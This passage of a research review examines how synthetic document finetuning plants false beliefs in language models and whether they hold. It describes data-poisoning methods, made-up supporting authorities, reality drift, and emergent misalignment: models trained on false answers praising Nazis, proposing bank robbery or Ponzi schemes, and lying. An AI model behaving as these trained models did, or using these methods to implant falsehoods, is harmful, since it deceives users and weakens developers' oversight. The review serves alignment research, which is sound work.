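A stricter test gave a different result. The researchers planted 20 false and 20 true claims together in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 subjects they had not touched. They trained a probe to separate truth from falsehood on 59 of the 60 subjects and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each subject. Because some of the planted claims were true, the probe could not succeed just by detecting which claims were planted. It still identified most of the planted falsehoods as false. Among the SDF falsehoods, it missed every one about events after the model's knowledge cutoff, three of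 the five about events shortly before it, and no others.

Most SDF falsehoods could therefore still be distinguished from truths in the model's internal state, but this doesn't necessarily mean the model disbelieved them. The synthetic documents contained far more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probe seems to have relied partly on how normal a statement sounded. But the probe also relied on signals that the model associates with hypothetical situations, which would be consistent with the model having stored the claim as a supposition.

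### The false law of gravity

Doubling the distance between two bodies cuts the gravitational force between them to a quarter, whereas an inverse-cube law would cut it to an eighth. Wang and colleagues trained Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, on documents asserting that gravity follows the inverse-cube law. The model used this false law when given a physics problem. But when shown descriptions of both laws and asked which was more likely to be true, it recognised that gravity does not follow an inverse-cube law. Slocum and colleagues found much the same split. Their model used the false law to solve problems but identified it as false when asked to critique a text that stated it.

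The false law conflicts with much of astronomy. Neptune is about 30 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is. Under the real law, the length of a planet's year grows with its distance to the power of 1.5, so Neptune's year lasts about 165 Earth years. Under the false law, it would grow with the square of the distance, and Neptune's year would last about 900 Earth years. But astronomers have watched Neptune complete an orbit since they discovered it in 1846. Circular orbits would also be unstable, so a slight nudge could send a planet spiralling into the Sun or away from it.

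A model that has kept its ordinary knowledge of astronomy therefore has ample grounds for rejecting the law, if it uses that knowledge. A textbook problem that gives two masses and a distance can be solved with a formula alone. The model is more likely to compare the formula with other things it knows when asked for a critique.

The two answers look like fragmented belief, with one fragment for calculating and another for judging. The wording of the request may partly explain them more simply, since asking for the error in a text implies that the text contains one, and the inverse-cube law is an obvious candidate. But the wording can't fully explain them, because SDF models that received the same request about more plausible falsehoods usually failed to spot them.

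Unlike a language model, a person with fragmented beliefs can drop a false one for good after a conversation, as Anna did when her friend pointed out her mistake about the Eiffel Tower. An ordinary conversation doesn't change a language model's weights, so a model that has just rejected the false law can use it again in the next conversation, no matter how many times it has been corrected this way.

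Slocum and colleagues report that the false law also affected their model's estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. So in this case, the model neither retained the falsehood when scrutinizing it nor kept it separate from its other beliefs.

The case also bears on Yudkowsky's puzzle about 222 + 222 = 555. He expected such an exception to break down on problems far from the training examples. The gravity model applied its falsehood to problems unlike its training documents, but failed when it had to judge the claim directly. However, the false law replaces the true one everywhere, so a model can apply it uniformly. The wrong sum should be harder to maintain because it is a single exception among correct sums. Wang and colleagues also tried to implant the claim that the answers to mathematical expressions depend on where one is on Earth. They classed it as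 egregious, the category of claims that models believed least.

### Which falsehoods take hold?

In their strictest tests, Wang and colleagues found that belief fell steadily as the claims became less plausible. Slocum and colleagues tried to predict, before training, how strongly the model would believe each claim. Asking the untrained model to rate each claim from 1 to 10 worked rather badly. The probability it gave to the false answer in multiple-choice questions was a better predictor, and on most tests it accounted for nearly 60 per cent of the variation among the 24 claims (r² near 0.6).

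Entrenchment theory predicts something similar but doesn't specify whether entrenchment comes from evidence or from explanatory power. A model's probability for an answer depends partly on how often and how consistently its training text supported that answer, which is closer to evidence. But the law of gravity has both strong evidence and high explanatory power, so its resistance doesn't show which of the two is responsible.

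Baking temperatures make a better test. Countless recipes say 350°F, but hardly anything else depends on it. If a belief's entrenchment depended only on the evidence for it, the false temperature should have been very hard to plant. Wang and colleagues did class it as egregious, but Qwen still defended it after long reasoning. This is only one example, but it suggests that a well-attested fact is easier to overturn when few other facts depend on it. The Eiffel Tower's location is also well attested, and few other facts depend on it.

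The number of documents clearly mattered, but an entrenchment ordering doesn't represent the amount of evidence. Belief usually appeared between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, and for egregious claims it kept growing after that. Ranking theory describes this better, because separate reports add up until they outweigh the original belief, though copies of a report add nothing. Slocum and colleagues tested something close to this by training on fewer distinct documents, repeated more often to keep the total amount of training the same. For one egregious claim, about comments in computer code, going from 40,000 distinct documents to 2,000 lowered belief from 80 to 50 per cent. For more plausible claims, repetition did almost as well as new documents.

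The models did not weigh sources sensibly. Spohn's reasoner gives more weight to a zoologist writing in *Nature* than to a sensational newspaper. But Slocum and colleagues rewrote their documents to attribute the claims to famous people and institutions, to invented ones or to nobody in particular, and found that it made no difference.

They then put a notice at the top of every document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. This weakened belief in the egregious claims and had little or no effect on the others. The models interpreted the notice correctly when asked whether to trust the documents, but did not apply it during training.

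Training did not implant the falsehood when the researchers used conversations instead of documents and began them with an instruction to pretend that the claim was true. Once they removed the instruction, the model answered truthfully again. They suspect that the training changed how the model plays a role but not how it ordinarily answers.

SDF comes close to satisfying AGM theory's Success postulate when the claim is plausible. That postulate requires a reasoner to accept whatever sentence it receives. With egregious claims, SDF is more like credibility-limited revision, in which a reasoner accepts only sentences it finds credible, but the line between the two is not sharp because enough documents can still make the model accept some egregious claims.

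### A model that believes whatever the prompt states

SDF requires a new round of training for every falsehood. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to train one model that would believe any claim they put in a marked field of its prompt. They built a collection of about 10,000 false claims and trained the model on documents about them, placing the field with the relevant claim before each document. Then they filled the field with claims the model had not been trained on. Their main experiments used Qwen3-8B.

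An answer counted as showing belief only if it followed the claim and never mentioned the prompt as the source, even in the reasoning the model wrote out first. On simple questions about new claims, the original model met this standard 9 per cent of the time. Training on 100 claims raised the figure to 65 per cent, and training on 10,000 raised it to 86 per cent. The new claims came from the same generator as the training claims, which probably helped. On false claims from two public collections, the rates were lower but followed a similar trend.

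One test claim was that New York City is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas. To see whether a model had absorbed it, the researchers asked for the elevation of Canada's capital in metres, or for an itinerary suited to the city's climate and altitude. The new model did nearly as well as models trained by ordinary SDF on a single claim, both on questions about a claim's consequences and on rough estimates, except when the claim was about events after its knowledge cutoff.

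The model was weaker under push-back. The researchers asked it whether it was sure, since reliable sources disagreed, and then told it that authoritative references said the opposite. It kept the false claim more often than the original model with the same prompt, but less often than models trained by ordinary SDF. One possible reason is that a prompt gives the claim without support, whereas ordinary SDF also supplies thousands of documents that support it.

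The model partly compensated for this by inventing its own support for the bare claim it had received. In two answers, it made up authorities for the claim and dismissed the true account as outdated, though nobody had given it these extra falsehoods.

These results depend a good deal on the definition of belief. In a smaller experiment, the original model went along with 30 per cent of new claims, but only 8 per cent when answers that cited the prompt were excluded. Claims about events after the model's knowledge ended were among the easiest to plant in the experiments of Slocum and colleagues, but they were a weak point here. The model knew nothing else about those events, so it tended to say where it had got the information, and the researchers counted that as a failure. But a person can name the source of a claim and still believe it, as Anna could if she had read about the tower in a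 guidebook.

Sutradhar and Roger also tried rewarding the model for following the claim without naming its source. This raised scores, but they warn that the model may simply have learned to stop mentioning the prompt. To look for hidden disbelief, they used a Jacobian lens, which translates a model's internal state into the words it points towards, and counted words such as "false" and "wrong". For false claims, the original model's internal state produced many such words, while the trained model's produced hardly more than it did for true claims.

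### Do these tests measure belief?

A model can behave as if a claim were true because someone has asked it to. One critic repeated part of Wang and colleagues' work with a false claim about honey going bad, and found that a model instructed to pretend the claim was true scored 100 per cent on all four of their main tests. Since that model was only pretending, a perfect score on those tests isn't enough to establish belief.

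Slocum and colleagues repeated this with their own tests. Their pretending model did well on direct questions but much worse once they also told it to scrutinise its reasoning, whereas SDF models still did well. They concluded that SDF models are not just pretending. But the critic's pretending model had still scored close to 100 per cent when given similar instructions. The outcome evidently depends on how the instructions are worded, so the test is an unreliable way to tell belief from pretence.

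The critic proposed setting the falsehood against another goal the model has learned. A model that is only playing along with the claim that bleach makes a good sports drink should stop when a user is about to drink some. A first attempt was largely inconclusive, and another researcher replied that the model trained on the bleach claim did not seem to have learned it very well.

Truth probes do not always match a model's behaviour. Prompting was about as effective as SDF at making the standard probes classify a false claim as true, although prompted models often abandoned the claim as soon as someone challenged them. Sturgeon and colleagues adapted the tests of belief depth to models playing historical figures and found the opposite mismatch. After one intensive kind of character training, Llama 3.3 70B defended the figures' outdated beliefs against a challenge 62 per cent of the time and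 reasoned from them 70 per cent of the time, but its probe scores for those beliefs had moved only about 12 per cent of the way from false to true. They caution that probes might detect how coherent or likely a statement is instead of whether the model believes it. There is no third measure to determine which is right when behaviour and probes disagree.

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that checking whether SDF implanted a belief requires essentially the same methods as checking whether an untouched model has one. Researchers therefore can't test those methods on a model by assuming it believes what they trained it to believe. Whether a belief shows up in some settings and not in others probably also depends more on its content than on how the model acquired it, so each claim needs its own test.

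The scoring makes some of the results look more clear-cut than they are. Slocum and colleagues discarded answers that did not clearly favour either the truth or the falsehood, so the rates of belief count only the answers that took a side. On open questions about events after the model's knowledge cutoff, the untrained model declined to answer about half the time, and even the SDF models declined about a fifth of the time.

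People disagree more sharply about whether the models believe the answers they give. One critic of SDF compared the trained models to party members in the Soviet Union, who learned what the newspapers said and repeated it on suitable occasions. A supporter replied that the training uses documents that look like web pages and never teaches the model to recite anything in conversation. Models that were told about the technique and asked for the truth also kept giving the planted answers. This is a fair reply for these models, but a model might also fail to find the truth because it is bad at examining itself.

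Wang and colleagues describe a more demanding standard, which requires that a model be unable to distinguish planted falsehoods from truths even after further training to do so. The strict probes come close to this test, and most of the falsehoods failed them. On present evidence, SDF produces something much nearer to belief than a direct edit does, but the model seems to retain part of what it had learned before, especially when the planted claim is implausible.

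### Would a more capable model notice?

All these models are much weaker than the best of late 2026. The most capable ones tested were GPT-4.1 and a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and most of the detailed results come from Llama 3.3 70B. Sutradhar and Roger used models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. For the leading models, we can only extrapolate from trends.

Neither greater ability nor knowledge of the technique protected models from implanted falsehoods in these experiments. Slocum and colleagues planted six falsehoods in models with 1 to 72 billion parameters and found that larger models believed them as strongly as smaller ones, or more so. GPT-4.1, which they trained on conversations instead of documents, took them up especially well. Wang and colleagues found that belief in egregious claims stayed roughly constant across three Claude models of increasing ability. Slocum and colleagues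 also trained a model on 40,000 paraphrases of an article describing SDF before they planted the falsehoods, and it believed them just as much.

Extending those lines very far is risky. Sutradhar and Roger expect more capable models to have firmer prior knowledge, examine themselves better and notice more conflicts. Slocum and colleagues think their reasoning model may have kept its falsehoods because its training never rewarded it for questioning its firm beliefs. Developers could start rewarding such questioning, or the reward could come with training on problems where a mistaken assumption leads to failure. The inverse-cube law is another reason for caution, because even a small model could reject it once the task called for a judgement. A more capable model might make that judgement without being asked.

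Wang and colleagues also say they had not thoroughly tested what happens when a model repeatedly encounters contrary information during long use. Having a model reflect privately for two pages does not test this well. A model that books travel would find the Eiffel Tower's Paris address the first time it looked for tickets, and would have to explain the address away or give up the false belief.

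## What else changes in a model trained on a falsehood?

Even a deeply held falsehood may not be isolated, because the training that instilled it may also have had unintended effects on the model's other beliefs, or even on how it treats people.

### Nearby and distant beliefs

One researcher looked for such changes in two small Llama models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, using SDF to plant three falsehoods, one at a time. The falsehoods were bad advice about baking cakes (such as putting frozen butter in the batter), the 2024 discovery of a dwarf planet called MakeMake II, and the claim that the answers to mathematical expressions depend on geographical location. Each falsehood came with 20 statements that would be more likely if it were true. For example, if a new dwarf planet had been discovered in 2024, schools would be more likely to have updated their science lessons in 2025. A truth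 probe scored every statement from 0 (false) to 1 (true), and the table shows how the average scores changed.

| Falsehood | 3B model: the falsehood | 3B model: related statements | 8B model: the falsehood | 8B model: related statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cakes | +0.53 | +0.27 | +0.38 | −0.02 |
| Dwarf planet | +0.05 | +0.05 | +0.09 | −0.06 |
| Mathematics | +0.21 | +0.10 | +0.54 | +0.16 |

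In the smaller model, related statements moved in the expected direction all three times, but the training also shifted unrelated statements. In the larger model, related statements clearly moved only after training on the falsehood about mathematics, and unrelated ones hardly moved.

The larger model's result for cakes is weak evidence of an isolated belief. The average score for the falsehood rose a lot while the average for its consequences did not rise, but each average covers only about 20 statements. The smaller model's probe had also scored MakeMake II at 0.94 before any training on it, perhaps only because the claim sounded plausible.

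The researcher also tested 40 plain statements, such as that the Great Wall is in China or that Shakespeare wrote *The Hunger Games*. Before training, the larger model's average score was 0.88 higher for true statements than for false ones. After training on a falsehood, the gap was between 0.67 and 0.78. Training on flight-booking dialogues or ordinary assistant conversations did not change the gap, which suggests that the false content narrowed it. But training on mathematics problems also narrowed it, to 0.75, so unfamiliar text may be enough to cause the effect.

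Such effects seem to spread further when the training text states opinions than when it states facts. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* (ICML 2026) reports that training models on liberal or conservative conversations shifted their political answers, most on direct questions and less on questions further from the topic. The training also affected a separate task that measured gender bias. Other models were given facts about factory farming, the gig economy and unnecessary medical diagnoses through SDF. They changed their tone on direct questions about those subjects, but not on loosely related questions or in practical tasks.

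Slocum and colleagues found a wider spread than this when their model cited an invented finance researcher in advice about a master's course. But the two experiments measured different things. A model can use a planted fact wherever it is relevant without changing its general attitudes.

Training on opinions can affect a much wider range of a model's views than training on factual claims. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) describes versions of GPT-4.1 trained only on economic questions with a left-wing or right-wing slant. A right-wing version, asked what it thought about Black people, attributed remaining disparities mainly to skills and preferences rather than discrimination. Left-wing versions showed some openness to political violence. A person's economic views are a much better guide to their other views than a fact they report about factory farming, so a model that learns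 to write like someone with those economic views may pick up the others too.

### Harry Potter becomes half real

Models trained by SDF can also become somewhat worse at telling what exists from what doesn't. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, call this reality drift. They gave models sentences such as "Is Tavoxidine real or fictional? It is" and compared the probabilities of "real" and "fictional" as the next word. They made up the name Tavoxidine, and it appeared nowhere in the training documents.

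The largest drift came from documents describing an AI system with an odd habit, such as constantly bringing up animal welfare. After this training, the probability that the model Qwen3-14B assigned to Harry Potter being real rose from 1 to 55 per cent, and the probability for the Tyrell Corporation, from the film *Blade Runner*, rose from 3 to 53 per cent. Documents that planted ordinary false facts did less damage, though still a fair amount. Sutradhar and Roger likewise found that SDF on a single fact made it harder for a model to tell real things from invented ones.

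A model trained this way also becomes less decisive. Nutter and colleagues asked models to choose between two items at a time from a list of 500 and estimated the probability, P, of choosing one item over the other. Decisiveness is the average of |2P − 1|, so a model that always makes the same choice for a given pair scores 1 and one that picks at random scores 0.

Believing the falsehoods turned out not to be the main cause of the damage. Most researchers apply SDF to a finished assistant. Nutter and colleagues instead took an early version of the model, from before its assistant training, trained it on the documents, recorded how its weights changed, and added that change to the assistant:

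grafted weights = assistant weights + (early weights after SDF − early weights before SDF).

They call this grafting. The next table gives their results for five false facts on a scale of 0 to 100. For the ordinary SDF row, they stopped training once the model believed the falsehoods about as strongly as the grafted model did.

| | Belief in the falsehoods | Gap between real and made-up names | General ability | Decisiveness |
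|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 9.8 | 87.3 | 78.9 | 65.3 |
| SDF on the assistant | 84.2 | 60.3 | 66.3 | 33.1 |
| Grafting | 81.8 | 80.5 | 78.1 | 60.1 |

The two methods planted the falsehoods about equally well, but grafting avoided most of the side effects. In a further experiment, Nutter and colleagues used SDF on the early version of a model and then did their own assistant training. Its belief in made-up names was only 5 points higher than a comparison model's. Much of what changes in a model after SDF therefore comes from training a finished assistant on thousands of odd documents.

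Grafting helps keep a falsehood from changing distant beliefs, but it doesn't protect closely related ones. A model with a grafted belief that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome might still treat Harry Potter as fictional, yet conclude that the tower is in Italy.

### From wrong sums to bad conduct

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write computer code with hidden security flaws. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with code. They called this emergent misalignment. (A misaligned model behaves in ways its developers would not want, in this case harmfully or maliciously.)

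False advice has the same effect. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on incorrect answers in one field at a time, including health, law, mathematics and car maintenance. When a user who needed money quickly asked the car-maintenance model for ideas, its suggestions included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. But bad advice about brakes or medicines can hurt people, so the model might have learned to be harmful rather than to be wrong.

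In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) used false answers that were mostly harmless. They had a model write wrong answers to questions about mathematics, trivia, cooking and the rules of sports, then rewrite them three times to make them more wrong. A second model rated the results, and the researchers sorted them into five levels. For a trivia question about where to go to see the Eiffel Tower, the mildest wrong answer, from a small model, was Madrid, the middle one was London, and the worst was that the tower was floating in the Gulf of Mexico.

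The researchers then trained a copy of Qwen3.6-27B on each level and asked it unrelated questions that tend to reveal misalignment. The copy trained on mildly wrong mathematics gave misaligned answers 4 per cent of the time. The copy trained on the most wrong mathematics gave them more than 60 per cent of the time, although its general ability had barely fallen. The other three subjects followed the same pattern. The less the original model believed a set of answers, the more misaligned the copy trained on them became, with correlations above 0.8 on one set of test questions and above 0.7 on another.

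When asked open questions, the trained models gave answers about as wrong as those in their training data. But when the same kind of question came with a list of options, they still assigned the true answer the highest probability, so training had not simply replaced one belief with another. This is close to the prediction that a system trained on 222 + 222 = 555 might give 555 as its answer but use 444 in calculations.

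### One false fact at a time

Developers are unlikely to train a model on absurd arithmetic by accident, but they often update single facts. A model cannot distinguish a true update from a falsehood if the update contradicts what it learned earlier. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with 12 facts that the model clearly knew, including that Britain voted to leave the European Union and that Germany legalised cannabis.

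For each fact, a model answered 120 questions in three ways. In the first, it told the truth. In the second, the researchers instructed it to answer incorrectly on the basis of a false claim and never admit that the claim was false. In the third, they described a world in which the false claim was true, along with what had followed from it, and told the model that it knew this to be true. They deleted the instructions before training, so the trained model saw only the questions and answers.

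They then measured how much of the original belief had survived, using a truth probe:

surviving belief = (average score of true statements − average score of false statements) / typical spread of scores.

Every model trained on the second kind of answers asserted its falsehood. Those that still represented the truth most strongly were also the most misaligned, with a correlation of 0.96 on the first set of test questions and 0.77 on the second. The coherent story produced less misalignment than the instruction to assert the falsehood for 11 of the 12 facts on both sets of questions. For the twelfth, about mitochondria, one set showed no difference.

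Villegas-Suarez and colleagues conclude that the harm comes from asserting what one does not believe. If they are right, trying to isolate a falsehood is itself risky. Training a model to say that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, while leaving its knowledge of Paris untouched, creates a conflict between what the model says and what it represents as true. Training it on a story like the one Bruno's father told, about engineers and a ship, would be safer because it would change more of the model's beliefs and leave fewer that contradict the falsehood.

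Ordinary screening would not catch the problem. A filter for harmful text flagged at most 2.25 per cent of any false-fact dataset, but about 76 per cent of a dataset of bad medical advice and 97 per cent of one of risky financial advice.

### Disbelief, character or surprise

The two experiments fit together less well than that conclusion suggests. With single facts, models were most misaligned when the truth probe still separated the truth clearly from the falsehood. With the graded wrong answers, the more wrong the answers were, the more misaligned the model was and the less clearly the probe separated those answers from the truth after training. Only the multiple-choice probabilities still favoured the truth. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues call both situations internal inconsistency, but the evidence of disbelief comes from the probe in the first experiment and from the multiple-choice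 probabilities, which contradict the probe, in the second.

The correlation of 0.96 also excludes a fact about Pluto, on which the model was more misaligned than its surviving belief predicted. Dropping one outlier from 12 points can make a correlation look much stronger. Models trained on the coherent story were also less misaligned than the others at the same level of surviving belief, so belief was not the only factor.

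A rival explanation is that the model learns a character. It can imitate many kinds of speaker, and one who confidently gives false answers is probably not honest. If an honest speaker gets one easy question in 100 wrong and a liar gets them all wrong, three wrong answers in a row multiply the odds that the speaker is a liar by a million. Saying that a tower floats in the Gulf of Mexico is even harder to explain as an honest mistake than saying it is in Madrid, so this explanation also predicts that worse answers do more harm.

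Two studies provide direct evidence that characters matter. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found a pattern of internal activity in GPT-4o that they call a toxic persona. Strengthening it made the ordinary model misaligned, and weakening it made misaligned versions behave better. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found that harmful training of four other models strengthened patterns linked to deception, sarcasm and manipulation. They searched a collection of web text for the origin of these patterns and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

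*Knowingly Wrong* addresses this by measuring eight character traits in the training answers. The two false versions scored about the same, even though one did more harm. The results for individual facts are less clear. On seven facts examined closely, the answers written under the instruction to assert a falsehood scored higher for sycophancy every time, and higher for dishonesty on four. A model told to answer incorrectly and never admit it may well write in a slightly different voice, and the trained model could learn that voice even after the researchers had deleted the instruction.

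Experiments that give the model an excuse for its wrong answers separate the two explanations better. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained models on bad examples, including lies about trivia, with an added instruction that made the bad answers acceptable. The models still produced answers they had every reason to disbelieve, yet they behaved well on ordinary test questions. So giving false answers isn't enough to cause general misalignment. A defender of *Knowingly Wrong* could reply that someone who answers wrongly on request isn't asserting anything. But that reply makes insincerity the cause of the harm, and insincerity is hard to distinguish from a dishonest character.

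The added instruction did not remove the bad behaviour completely. The behaviour came back when a prompt resembled the instruction, sometimes even when the prompt meant the opposite. Dubiński and colleagues found the same thing in a model trained mostly on good recipes, plus some fish recipes with poisonous ingredients. The model behaved normally when a user mentioned being bored on a road trip, but 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. Its bad behaviour was compartmentalised, rather like Lewis's two maps of Princeton.

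Training that gives a model a new character can also give it new beliefs. Sturgeon and colleagues trained Llama 3.3 70B on bad medical advice that never mentioned history, then used truth probes on falsehoods about other subjects. Statements that denied historical atrocities or praised the people responsible moved 28 per cent of the way from false to true, compared with 5 per cent for historical figures' outdated beliefs after ordinary role-play training. The model trained on bad advice defended false statements 56 per cent of the time when challenged and reasoned from them 82 per cent of the time. It seemed partly to believe what it said about history rather than merely to be lying.

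Surprise might also explain some of the results. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, trained models on 1,320 short texts, one at a time. After training on a text that claimed people associate joy with the colour vermilion, a model began to describe polluted water, sand and human skin as vermilion. Texts had this effect mainly when the model had given the key word a probability below about one in 1,000 before training. Very wrong answers are also very improbable, so they may change a model more whether or not it disbelieves them. But the effect was much weaker on unrelated themes, and surprise doesn't explain why a model would turn malicious instead of just confused.

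In the OpenAI experiments, training on subtly false advice did slightly more harm than training on obviously false advice. If disbelief or surprise were the whole explanation, the obvious kind should have done more. The difference may come from the scoring, which set aside absurd answers as incoherent, because models trained on obvious falsehoods gave more of those answers. A dishonest character would also explain it, because someone who lies subtly is more sinister than someone who says absurd things.

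On balance, a learned character explains more of these results than disbelief does. The two explanations are compatible, since the conflict between what a model says and what it represents as true could be part of what marks a speaker as dishonest. A direct test would be to plant a falsehood deeply by SDF in one copy of a model, leave a second copy alone, and then train both on identical false answers. If disbelief causes the bad behavior, the first copy should behave much better than the second. If the voice of the answers causes it, both should behave about equally badly. The experiments in *Knowingly Wrong* did not include SDF.

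### Falsehoods nobody meant to plant

A model can also pick up a falsehood from a document that denies it. *Epistemic Goggles* (Penman, 2026) describes Negation Neglect, in which a model trained on documents marked as fictional still believes their main claims. Slocum and colleagues had seen a mild form of this effect when a notice calling their documents false barely weakened most of the planted beliefs.

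The researchers who named the effect tested it much harder. They invented six claims, including that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics and that Queen Elizabeth II wrote a textbook on the programming language Python. They wrote documents that presented a claim as true, and surrounded the text with several sentences warning that the claim was false. The table shows how often Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, a far larger model than most in these experiments, answered as though the claims were true.

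| What the model received | Belief in the claims |
|---|---|
| No documents | 2.5% |
| Training on documents without warnings | 92.4% |
| Training on documents with warnings | 88.6% |
| Documents with warnings in the prompt, and no training | 15.3% |

The model interpreted the warnings correctly when they were in a prompt, but they made almost no difference when it was trained on the same documents. Warnings before and after every sentence that mentioned the claim did not help either. Adding the true story, with the name of the real winner, lowered belief to 39.9 per cent. Putting the denial inside the sentence, as in "Ed Sheeran did not win the 100m gold", lowered belief to 0 per cent for one claim and 7 per cent for another.

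The researchers also showed that a model can learn the documents and still deny the claim. They trained a smaller model on documents that repeatedly denied a claim that Vesuvius erupted in 2015, and on conversations in which the model did not accept the claim. It learned to predict the documents as well as a model trained without those conversations. But when the researchers removed the conversations and continued training on the documents, the model's belief in the eruption rose quickly. Training of this kind seems to favour storing the claim as true, though nobody has explained why.

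Warnings about conduct can fail in the same way. One model was trained on harmful conversations that each began with a notice that a model should not answer like this. It became about as misaligned as a model trained without the notice. Not all other models reacted this way.

This matters for falsehoods that enter a model by accident. Fact-checks, novels and lists of common myths all state things that their authors don't believe. A guidebook might print an article about the Eiffel Tower's move to Rome and label it as a joke underneath. A careful reader wouldn't believe that the tower had moved, but a model trained heavily on the article might.

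Ordinary training evidently gives models some protection against believing fiction, since they don't think Harry Potter is real before SDF. Plenty of text describes him as a character in a book, which may be enough to outweigh the novels. In an informal trial, models trained on false documents mixed with an equal number that denied the claim within the same sentence ended up with almost no belief in the more absurd claims. A user of the online forum LessWrong, gabeorosan, reports that crediting a document to a known fiction author, or having an expert deny its claims, reduced belief more than a bare statement that it was false. This may be because models have presumably seen many novels with authors' names on them and very few documents that begin with a statement that they are untrue.

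Models are most vulnerable to a false claim when few other documents discuss it. Retracted scientific papers are a likely case, because the text often stays online with a short retraction notice. In some rough early trials, models reported the retraction when asked about the paper itself, but repeated its conclusions when asked about the subject.
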